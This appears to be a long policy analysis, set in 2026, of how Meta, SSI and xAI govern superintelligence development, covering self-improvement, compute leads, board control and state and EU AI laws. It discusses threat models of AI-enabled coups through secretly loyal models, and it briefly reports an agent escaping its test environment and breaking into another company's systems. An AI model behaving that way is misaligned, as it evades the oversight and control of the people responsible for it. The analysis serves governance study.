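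The two explanations make different predictions about cases where the facts are inconvenient for Musk. To test them, people with opposing politics could agree in advance on 400 equally difficult questions that court records, company filings or official statistics can answer. A wrong answer would flatter Musk or his allies on half of the questions and harm them on the other half. If Grok got 40 wrong through honest mistakes, about 20 of the errors would be flattering, and 30 or more would be flattering only about once in 900 such tests. The testers should put the same questions to other companies' models, in case a bias comes from text that every developer uses. They should also report the errors to xAI and record whether it corrects the flattering ones as quickly as the harmful ones.

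Testers could then look for the source of any bias by running the same model with and without its standing instructions, and with different search tools. Miyazaki and Hall's study of a Japanese election included a version of Grok that could search only the web. *Don't Change My View* (2025) offers a way to audit a model from the outside for ideological steering, so testers could repeat the check after each update. Musk's proposed reviews by rival laboratories would happen before a release, so they would miss instructions added later.

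Outside tests can reveal a bias but not who introduced it or why. To find that out, inspectors who don't depend on xAI or on federal contracts would need a dated record of every change to Grok's instructions, the graders' guidelines and the choice of training data. xAI could keep the training records confidential and still publish every instruction automatically, as Willison suggested in July 2025.

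## What happens to each plan if one developer gets far ahead

People who distrust Grok can compare its answers with those of other companies' models, because several developers have models of similar ability. These comparisons would be much less useful if one developer's AI became so good at AI research that other developers couldn't keep up.

### Recursive self-improvement and a decisive lead

Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. For example, a model might write faster training code that its developer uses to train a better model, which then finds improvements the first one missed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for a loop in which progress keeps getting faster even if the developer adds no staff or chips. AI could become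 able to do all of the research without reaching that point, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

A developer with a strong loop could pull away from its rivals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He thought a single project was more likely to get such a lead if AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days than if it took decades, because slower progress would give others time to catch up. Someone with a decisive advantage might not use it. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union, though its few bombs might not have been enough.

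### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

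The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take METR's word for some of its reasoning, including its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

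If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve 3 times as fast takes 3², or 9, times as much labour. Cotra's overall guess is slightly higher, at about 10 times, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

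None of this proves that the acceleration can sustain itself. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated what that would take, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, they estimated, each one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since AI agents began writing code, each point had raised productivity by about 9 per cent, but the researchers thought this figure had been rising and did not rule out its reaching the threshold soon.

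Outsiders might not notice when a developer gets far ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration became clear only when METR included the company's unreleased models. No comparable outside study of Meta, SSI or xAI seems to exist.

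### Zuckerberg's 100-times case

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg warns that a self-improving system could theoretically find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity, and so outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute.

The arithmetic uses effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If a new method gets the same result with half the compute, one chip running it counts as two. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, and one system runs on a single unit at 100 times the usual efficiency. That system has 100 units of effective compute, and everyone else combined has 99.

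More generally, a system with a share f of the world's compute and an efficiency multiplier m has more effective compute than all the others together when f × m is greater than 1 − f, or:

f > 1 ÷ (1 + m)

The system needs just under 1 per cent of the world's compute with a multiplier of 100, and about 9 per cent with a multiplier of 10. The five companies that own two-thirds of the world's compute have about 13 per cent each on average. A company that put its whole share into one system would need a multiplier of only 6.5, so a gain much smaller than Zuckerberg's could be dangerous if a large company achieved it.

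A 100-fold gain isn't absurd, at least on narrow tasks. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reported that the speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. But speeding up one piece of code speeds up training as a whole much less. If two steps each take half the training time, making one of them 100 times faster only cuts the total by about half.

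### Whether giving people most of the compute would work

Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta, other leading labs and cloud companies to build enough compute to stay competitive in AI self-improvement while committing "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals. He doesn't say how large that majority should be.

Suppose people direct 90 of 100 units of compute, and the other 10 run a self-improving system that becomes 100 times as efficient. If the efficiency gain applies only to that system, it has the equivalent of 1,000 units. People then direct about 8 per cent of the effective compute, even though they still have 90 per cent of the chips. For people to direct half, the system would have to run on less than one unit. But Zuckerberg writes that any lab that doesn't give a "substantial amount" of compute to self-improvement will fall behind.

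If the gain spreads to everyone, people have 9,000 units against the system's 1,000, and the original 90 per cent majority returns. The remedy therefore depends on how far people's systems lag behind the leading one. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year and people get each improvement d years late, the leader's multiplier is:

m = g^d

With 90 units against 10, people direct most of the effective compute as long as m stays below 9. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms have become 3 to 10 times as efficient each year. Cotra's estimate suggests algorithms may now be improving up to three times as fast, which would turn a yearly gain of 3 times into 27 times (3 × 3 × 3).

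| Growth in efficiency | Leader's multiplier over systems two months behind | Longest delay that leaves people a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 1.2 | 24 months |
| 10 times a year | 1.5 | 11 months |
| 27 times a year | 1.7 | 8 months |
| 100 times a year | 2.2 | 6 months |
| 100 times a month | 10,000 | 2 weeks |

Zuckerberg's remedy works comfortably if competitors are two months behind and efficiency grows 27-fold a year, but it fails if a system becomes 100 times as efficient within a month, because that system gains an overwhelming advantage before anyone can copy it.

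This model is crude. It assumes that efficiency grows at a steady rate, although nobody expects it to keep growing 100-fold a month for long, and that the same gain applies to training and running AI systems. It treats everyone else as one team, but the owners of the other 99 units would probably not cooperate, so a leader might dominate with less than half of the effective compute. It also assumes that intelligence adds up. A thousand ordinary chess players can't reliably beat a grandmaster by voting on moves, so a modest lead in quality might matter more than a large lead in quantity. On the other hand, effective compute doesn't give anyone factories, soldiers or a legal right to govern.

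### Why a lead might stay short

Zuckerberg expects leads to be short because AI companies copy one another's innovations within months. Researchers take what they know to new employers, and companies can train models on a competitor's outputs. He also suggests that several labs could reach recursive self-improvement at around the same time, in which case their systems could check one another, although he doubts that anyone can count on them to be benevolent.

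A leader's progress may also slow down, which would give competitors time to catch up. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could cause a "growth spurt" that ends once it has improved the parts of training it is good at. A developer with brilliant AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments, and it might have to wait for test results that more intelligence couldn't speed up.

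These are good reasons to expect short leads while developers sell their best models. Self-improvement could weaken the first reason, because competitors can't train on the outputs of a model used only inside the company, and AI systems that do research don't resign to join another firm. Anthropic evidently thinks it has useful knowledge that its rivals lack, since it told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

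Faster progress also makes a short lead more valuable. If efficiency triples each year, a company with 13 per cent of the world's compute would need a lead of about 20 months to exceed everyone else combined. If it grows 27-fold each year, the company would need a lead of about 7 months.

### From a technical lead to political power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a small group with the most effective compute could come to rule a country.

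As armies and governments hand work to AI, fewer people are in a position to refuse an illegal order, and a head of state could insist on systems that obey him personally. Executives at the leading developer could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them before the government buys it. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and later engineers might never find it. The executives wouldn't need to control a whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces didn't intervene.

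A coup requires much less than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because the plotters only need to overcome one country's defences for a short time. A lead of a few months in hacking or planning might be enough. But AI must already be in positions of real power, so a government can make a coup harder, even if one developer is far ahead, by keeping people in command of its weapons or buying AI from several suppliers.

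Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend testing models for secret loyalties and giving several independent institutions access to the most powerful capabilities. Their second recommendation partly supports Zuckerberg, because a coup is easier when only the plotters have the best AI. But giving access to a legislature, the courts and rival parts of the armed forces could provide much of the protection without giving that AI to billions of people.

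### How a lead would affect the three plans

Meta's plan works only if gains spread quickly. Meta could do much of that itself, because most of its users' agents run on its servers and it could move them to a more efficient model overnight. But those users would depend on Meta to keep sharing its improvements when holding them back would be most profitable. Open weights would give users more independence, but only after a delay (about ten weeks for Muse Spark 1.2) and without the methods for training a better model.

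Zuckerberg also writes that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition" advancing its own goals. That isn't true by definition, because an AI could do research that people assigned to it and stop when told to. He accepts that such an AI's goals may conflict with many people's, and relies on the balance of power to contain it. If that balance fails, his plan offers little more than a call for labs to watch for harmful behaviour and "coordinate and adjust".

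If SSI's plan succeeded, SSI would be far ahead, because it would have the most powerful system in the world to itself for at least a while. Its small size would limit that power at first. SSI hasn't disclosed its share of the world's compute, but if it were 0.1 per cent, SSI would need to get about 1,000 times as much from each unit of compute to exceed everyone else combined. NVIDIA's chips will raise its share, and a company with a working superintelligence could easily raise money for more. SSI's secrecy would also slow the copying that might otherwise shorten its lead. Sutskever's expectation that several superintelligences will appear at about the same time is therefore important to the safety of SSI's plan, but SSI can't ensure that this happens.

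xAI's plan depends on the aims of whichever system gets ahead. If that system were Grok, people's safety would depend on whether its curiosity and care for humanity lasted through many generations of self-improvement. An AI can easily check whether new training code runs faster, but it has no comparable test of whether a successor still cares about people. Its aims could therefore drift while every measured result improved. If another company's system got ahead, Grok's devotion to truth would protect nobody. Musk's wish to build superintelligence first follows from this.

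### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far AI may surpass people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argue that limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people should change over time, and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on how well people can monitor what models do.

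OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For example, if a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower score means better prediction.

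Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He also published some of the company's internal scores, although they would show competitors where it stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a better basis for limits than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. A limit on compute would hardly affect a system that used 1 per cent of the world's chips, as in Zuckerberg's example, however capable the system became.

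Pachocki's measure, perplexity, covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Later training can make the model much better at research without improving its perplexity. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so their scores can't be compared without adjusting for this. A developer that knew the test text could train on it, but an independent tester could prevent this by using unpublished text.

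OpenAI's proposal would also do little about concentrated power, because it limits how capable each system is but not how many copies a company runs. A developer that reached the limit and then became 100 times as efficient could run 100 times as many copies. The limit might keep each copy under control, but the developer could still have more AI workers than everyone else combined.

Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive of a company that says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, when an agent got out of its test environment. But if developers judge their own safeguards,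 each can decide it is ready for the next threshold whenever it wants to cross it.

Even developers that want to slow down may need proof that others are doing the same. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic said it would pause only if other leading labs verifiably did so too, because stopping alone would merely change who was ahead. To verify a limit, inspectors would need to measure unreleased models and check that a company wasn't training another one elsewhere. They might still disagree with the company about the results. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Measurement is also getting harder as models improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities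 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

None of the three companies seems to have publicly responded to OpenAI's proposal. Under it, Meta would have to accept the kind of delays Zuckerberg has opposed. It would also have to check a model against the limit before publishing the weights, because it couldn't withdraw them afterwards. But a limit that every developer respected would make it less likely that one system could outwit all the personal agents in Meta's plan.

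SSI would have to let outsiders measure a system it wants to develop in private, and stop at the threshold even if it believed it could safely go further. Sutskever has said capping the most powerful systems would help. But he thinks superintelligence will need a new method. If SSI's system learned mainly through experience on the job, its skill at predicting text might be a poor measure of what it could do.

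xAI would have the most fundamental disagreement. OpenAI wants developers to stop where people would lose control, whereas Musk expects AI to pass that point and hopes that its values will keep people safe. He could accept the early thresholds, especially while xAI is behind. To accept the principle itself, he would have to give up building the kind of AI that his safety argument is about.

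## Who can overrule the head of each company

A limit on AI's capability, such as the one OpenAI has proposed, would only hold at a company if someone there could enforce it over the chief executive's objection. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk does at SpaceX, so nobody else can outvote them. SSI hasn't disclosed who, if anyone, could overrule Ilya Sutskever.

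### Extra votes, controlled companies and public benefit corporations

In an ordinary company, each share carries one vote. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him. Some companies also issue shares with extra votes, usually ten each, and the founder keeps most of them. If a founder owns all the ten-vote shares and no others, and these make up a fraction s of the company's shares, then:

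founder's share of the votes = 10s ÷ (1 + 9s)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder can outvote everybody else combined while owning just over 9 per cent of the company.

Stock exchanges call a company "controlled" if one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq, where SpaceX's shares trade, lets controlled companies skip several rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent. Independent directors don't work for the company or have certain financial ties to it, but they may still owe their seats to the controlling shareholder.

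A public benefit corporation is a business whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. Its directors must weigh that purpose against shareholders' returns, so they have legal protection if they turn down a profitable but dangerous project. The public generally can't sue a company that neglects its purpose, and although shareholders sometimes can, they have little reason to if they all want the profit.

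### Zuckerberg and Meta's directors

Zuckerberg has 61 per cent of Meta's votes but owns only about 13 per cent of the company, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, a responsible-investment network. He could sell nearly a third of his stake and still have a majority of the votes if the shares he sold lost their extra votes, as such shares usually do.

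Zuckerberg's share of the votes is even greater at Meta's shareholder meetings, because many small shareholders don't vote. Meta (2026) reported that 1.76 billion one-vote shares and 342 million ten-vote shares were represented at its annual meeting in May. Zuckerberg owns nearly all the ten-vote shares, so he had about 66 per cent of the votes there. A proposal he opposed could have received at most about 34 per cent.

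Shareholders at the meeting rejected all ten shareholder proposals, including one about the ten-vote shares. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* suggests phasing out those shares' extra votes within about seven years. In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the board replied that the present structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. That is a fair defence, since a founder who can't lose his job could delay a dangerous model for a year even if investors were furious, though nobody could make him do so.

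Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's August 2026 essay that neither he nor anyone else should be "a sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. Under a new rule, Meta's board approves the safety criteria for releasing models and reviews whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta is "founder-controlled", but pointed out that the chief executives of all the leading laboratories have extensive authority over releases. He encouraged the other laboratories to adopt a similar rule.

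The rule covers only releases, so it doesn't give the board a say over what Meta trains or how it uses a model internally. Yet Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous scenario is one where laboratories keep powerful models for themselves. The essay also doesn't specify whether the board must finish its review before a release, or whether it can block a model that fails. The timing is crucial for open weights because Meta can't recall them.

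Meta counts 11 of the 12 directors it nominated in 2026 as independent. They include the chief executives of Stripe, DoorDash and the Ultimate Fighting Championship, as well as Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm owns part of SSI. None of the 11 is an AI safety researcher, so they would depend heavily on Meta's staff or outside advisers to judge whether a model met the criteria.

Suppose the directors refused in August to approve a model that Zuckerberg wanted to release. They serve until the next annual meeting, so they might hold out for nine months, until the following May. That is a long time in an industry where Zuckerberg thinks a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. But a majority shareholder can often remove directors between meetings, and Zuckerberg might not need to, because directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to avoid the confrontation.

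The rule is still worth having because it could catch carelessness or make Zuckerberg think again, although it couldn't stop him once he had made up his mind. If he replaced directors who had objected to a release, the public would probably find out, and employees might resign in protest. Directors who accept a formal duty to review safety also run a greater legal risk if they ignore it. In 2025, Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta leaders agreed to a $190 million settlement with shareholders who had sued them over their handling of users' privacy.

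### From xAI to SpaceX

xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing the change. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for allegedly abandoning its own public mission.

The change probably made little difference to who controlled xAI, because Musk controlled it either way. But it removed a duty to consider the public purpose in later decisions, such as whether to merge with X or become part of SpaceX. SpaceX's prospectus describes both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control", which means Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time.

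SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June 2026. It planned to offer about 556 million one-vote shares at $135 each, which would raise $75 billion before costs. The prospectus put Musk's share of the votes after the sale at 82.4 per cent, or 82.3 per cent if the banks handling the sale used their option to buy more shares, which they did. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), issued for Europe, gives 83.6 per cent. The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026) puts the figure above 85 per cent by including share options and similar awards.

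Musk doesn't need such a large majority to control the board. The owners of SpaceX's ten-vote shares elect 51 per cent of the directors by themselves, as long as any of these shares exist. Musk will own 91.6 per cent of them, and others will own about 480 million. A ten-vote share generally becomes a one-vote share when its owner sells it. If the other owners kept theirs, Musk could sell about nine-tenths of his ten-vote shares and all his ordinary ones, and still choose most of the board while owning less than 4 per cent of the company.

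Directors can't dismiss Musk, because only holders of shares with ten votes each can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which overseers of large investment funds pointed out that, "as a mathematical matter", he would have to vote against himself to be removed. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called the provision "not common" because boards usually keep the power to remove a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Meta's directors, by contrast, could dismiss Zuckerberg before he replaced them.

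SpaceX has also made it hard for shareholders to go to court or put proposals to a vote. To sue directors on the company's behalf, an investor or group needs 3 per cent of the shares, which were worth about $53 billion at the expected offering price. Shareholders making a proposal need the same stake and must hold it for six months. They must also seek support from the holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes. Everyone except Musk has about 18 per cent of the votes between them, so nobody can meet that condition without asking him for support.

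SpaceX also won't have fully independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay, according to its prospectus, whereas Meta has an independent committee for both. The Council of Institutional Investors objected to the arrangement in a letter to SpaceX (CII, 2026), citing the principle of one vote per share, which it has held since 1985. Investors could have refused to buy the shares, but the sale went ahead.

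Founders often lose control as their companies issue more shares to pay for growth. Musk can avoid this for a long time by issuing shares that carry only one vote each. SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor will reduce his voting power by less than one percentage point, according to The Motley Fool. His family could keep control after his death, because his shares keep their extra votes in certain transfers within a family.

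Large customers may have more influence over Musk than shareholders do. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute. That is $15 billion a year, or about 80 per cent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Anthropic could seriously damage SpaceX's finances by leaving when its contract allowed. But this influence is poorly suited to governing Grok, since Anthropic is a competitor and mainly wants reliable computers.

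### Who owns Safe Superintelligence

Meta and SpaceX must publish their voting arrangements because anyone can buy their shares. SSI is privately held, so it does not have to. It does not seem to have disclosed how much of the company Sutskever owns, whether his shares carry extra votes, or who sits on its board. It also has not explained what rights its investors received or whether its charter commits it to a public purpose.

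More is known about SSI's funding. The company raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in spring 2025 at $32 billion. Globes lists Nvidia, Alphabet, Sequoia, Greenoaks, Atreides and the investor Yuri Milner among SSI's backers, along with the Israeli investors OurCrowd and VentureIsrael. It puts the total raised at $7 billion and Nvidia's latest contribution at about $5 billion. Added to the earlier $3 billion, Nvidia's contribution would bring the total to about $8 billion, so at least one of Globes's figures is probably approximate.

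SSI's valuation is also uncertain. Dina still gave it as $32 billion in July 2026, when Nvidia made its new investment, but that figure was more than a year old. Nvidia's $5 billion would amount to about 16 per cent of the company if SSI was worth $32 billion including that investment, but only 5 per cent if it was worth $100 billion. Neither stake would normally be enough to overrule a founder, although investors can negotiate a veto over particular decisions, such as a sale of the company.

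Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that SSI had rebuffed it. Sutskever later told Patel that Meta made the offer while SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation. "I said no," he said, but Daniel Gross, his co-founder and SSI's chief executive at the time, "in some sense said yes". Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever said nobody else from SSI went with him.

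This is the best public evidence of who decides at SSI. Sutskever was not yet chief executive, but he described the refusal as his own. He may have been speaking loosely, and the board may have agreed with him. Still, the episode suggests that he could keep the company independent even when another founder was tempted to leave. It doesn't show what would happen if he wanted to release a system that Daniel Levy, the remaining co-founder, considered unsafe.

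### A chip supplier as an investor

Nvidia could influence SSI even if it had no votes. SSI has no revenue, so it depends on investors' money to buy compute, and Nvidia provides both money and compute. If Sutskever did something Nvidia strongly disliked, Nvidia could decline to invest again or give other customers priority for its newest hardware.

Microsoft was in a similar position at OpenAI in November 2023. It had invested billions of dollars and supplied the company's compute, but it had no seat on the board that dismissed Sam Altman. Within three days, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. Most of the staff threatened to accept, which made it much harder for the board to keep him out.

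SSI has some protection against control by a chip supplier. Alphabet, which owns Google, makes its own AI chips and agreed in 2025 to supply SSI with them, so Sutskever could turn to Alphabet if Nvidia made demands, or to Nvidia if Alphabet did. Nvidia also sells to nearly every AI developer and would alarm its other customers if it tried to run one of them. Alphabet, however, competes with SSI and might not want it to become too successful.

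Nvidia probably cares more about how much compute SSI buys than about the aims of SSI's AI, but that could affect safety too. If Sutskever wanted to stop training for a year to study a worrying result, Nvidia would lose sales and other investors would wait longer for a return. SSI's research could also threaten Nvidia's business. Globes reported speculation that SSI's method would make models more efficient, so large AI companies would need fewer processors. An investment would let Nvidia profit even if demand fell this way, and might give it early warning.

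The unattributed estimate in Globes is weak evidence that investors are already pressing SSI for a product. The claim is plausible because venture funds eventually have to return money to their own backers, but Nvidia invested only a month before the article appeared, knowing that SSI had nothing to sell.

### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to give power over the chief executive to some people without a large financial stake. Both are public benefit corporations. In a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26 per cent of OpenAI's business and the right to appoint and remove all its directors. A safety committee of the foundation can halt a model's release.

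The main doubt is whether the foundation is independent enough to use these powers. Almost the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began, so the foundation's directors would mostly be overruling themselves. Even independent directors might find that legal power isn't enough, as OpenAI's earlier board did in 2023.

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust's design let them elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. Those directors can dismiss the chief executive. But Anthropic said at the time that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Shareholders might do so if the trustees obstructed a very profitable release. The trustees also depend on the company for much of what they know about its models.

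Zuckerberg could strengthen Meta's rule by borrowing from these arrangements. For example, he could let outside trustees choose the directors who review model releases, give those directors fixed terms, and require them to publish any refusal. He would also have to give up his power to cancel the arrangement with his own votes. Musk could do the same at SpaceX, but nobody could force him to because he controls the ten-vote shares.

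## What governments can require of each company

SpaceX and Meta both have to obey the law, even though nobody inside SpaceX can force Elon Musk to change course and Meta's directors could probably resist Mark Zuckerberg only for a while. Which laws apply depends mainly on how much compute a company has used in training, how much revenue it has, and whether it has put a model on the market. SSI falls outside most of these laws because it sells nothing.

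### Training compute

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws on the most powerful models. California's took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations such as additions), including those used in fine-tuning. New York and Illinois use the same threshold.

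To see how large that is, take an H100, a common NVIDIA chip, which performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training:

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

Running 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 of these chips takes about 290 days and costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. SpaceX and Meta have almost certainly passed the threshold with their best models. SSI has raised billions and could afford to pass it, but hasn't disclosed whether it has.

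Developers of any size that train a frontier model must publish a short report on the model's uses and restrictions when they release it, and must not materially mislead the public about catastrophic risks. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. California and Illinois also protect safety staff who report serious dangers.

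The laws define these incidents narrowly, as deaths or injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage), and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. An agent breaking into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, might not qualify if nobody was hurt and the agent hadn't deceived its developer.

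Compute is also becoming a worse measure of danger. If algorithms became 27 times as efficient in a year, a developer could use about 4 × 10²⁴ operations next year to match a model trained at the threshold this year, and would have none of these duties. SSI is especially likely to benefit, because Sutskever is looking for a new method instead of a larger version of the old one. California's technology department must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

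The threshold also misses people who modify open models. Someone who downloads Muse Spark Open and removes its safeguards uses only a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations, so California and New York wouldn't treat that person as a frontier developer.

### Revenue

The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of companies they control or that control them. Meta and SpaceX are far above that threshold. SSI has no revenue, and NVIDIA's would count toward SSI's total only if NVIDIA controls SSI.

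| Duty under at least one of the three laws | Meta and SpaceX | SSI, if it has trained a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes, but without fines |
| Publish a basic report when releasing a model | Yes | Yes, but without fines |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | No |
| Send officials summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| File a statement about ownership | Yes | No |
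| Hire an independent auditor every year | Yes | No |

In a safety framework, a company sets out how it will recognise a dangerous capability, respond to it, and protect unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover models used only internally. This partly addresses Zuckerberg's worry about laboratories that keep powerful models for themselves, though officials must keep the summaries they receive confidential.

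New York's requirements take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to file an ownership statement before it develops or runs a frontier model in the state. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, so officials would learn who owns SSI, but only once SSI had substantial sales. A listed company must name only owners of at least 50 per cent, so Zuckerberg, who controls Meta with about 13 per cent of its shares, might not be named.

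Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires ownership statements from 2027, and frameworks and audits from 2028. Auditors may see unredacted documents, but can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to their findings. They check whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

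None of the three laws lets officials block a model because it is dangerous. Only a state's attorney general can seek the main fines, which reach $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, they reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for Meta, which earns $1 million from advertising in a little over two minutes, so the laws' main effect is to create a record of what companies say they will do. If Meta published a framework and then ignored it, prosecutors, employees and investors could hold the company to it.

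Earlier versions of both the California and New York laws were stricter. California lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to answer opponents' concerns, according to the State Assembly's analysis. New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by compute and set fines ten times as high as the current ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A compute test could have covered a well-funded laboratory even if it had no revenue from customers.

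The revenue test sensibly aims to spare small companies the paperwork. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. But the test works badly for a straight shot to superintelligence. If SSI released its system in January 2027 and earned $2 billion from it that year, it would not become a large developer until January 2028. It would not have to publish a framework during the system's first year in public, when outsiders would have little experience of it.

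SSI could delay even the basic report. In California, giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so SSI could let a few hundred testers use its system first.

### Putting a model on the European market

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, such as Grok and Muse, once a company offers them in the EU. The company must document how it built each model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The company must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

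These duties don't depend on revenue, so they could apply to SSI on the day it launched a model in Europe. The Act doesn't cover research, testing and development before launch, but a provider that plans to launch in Europe has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold. A company with no such plans could train a superintelligence and use it privately for years without having any duties under the Act.

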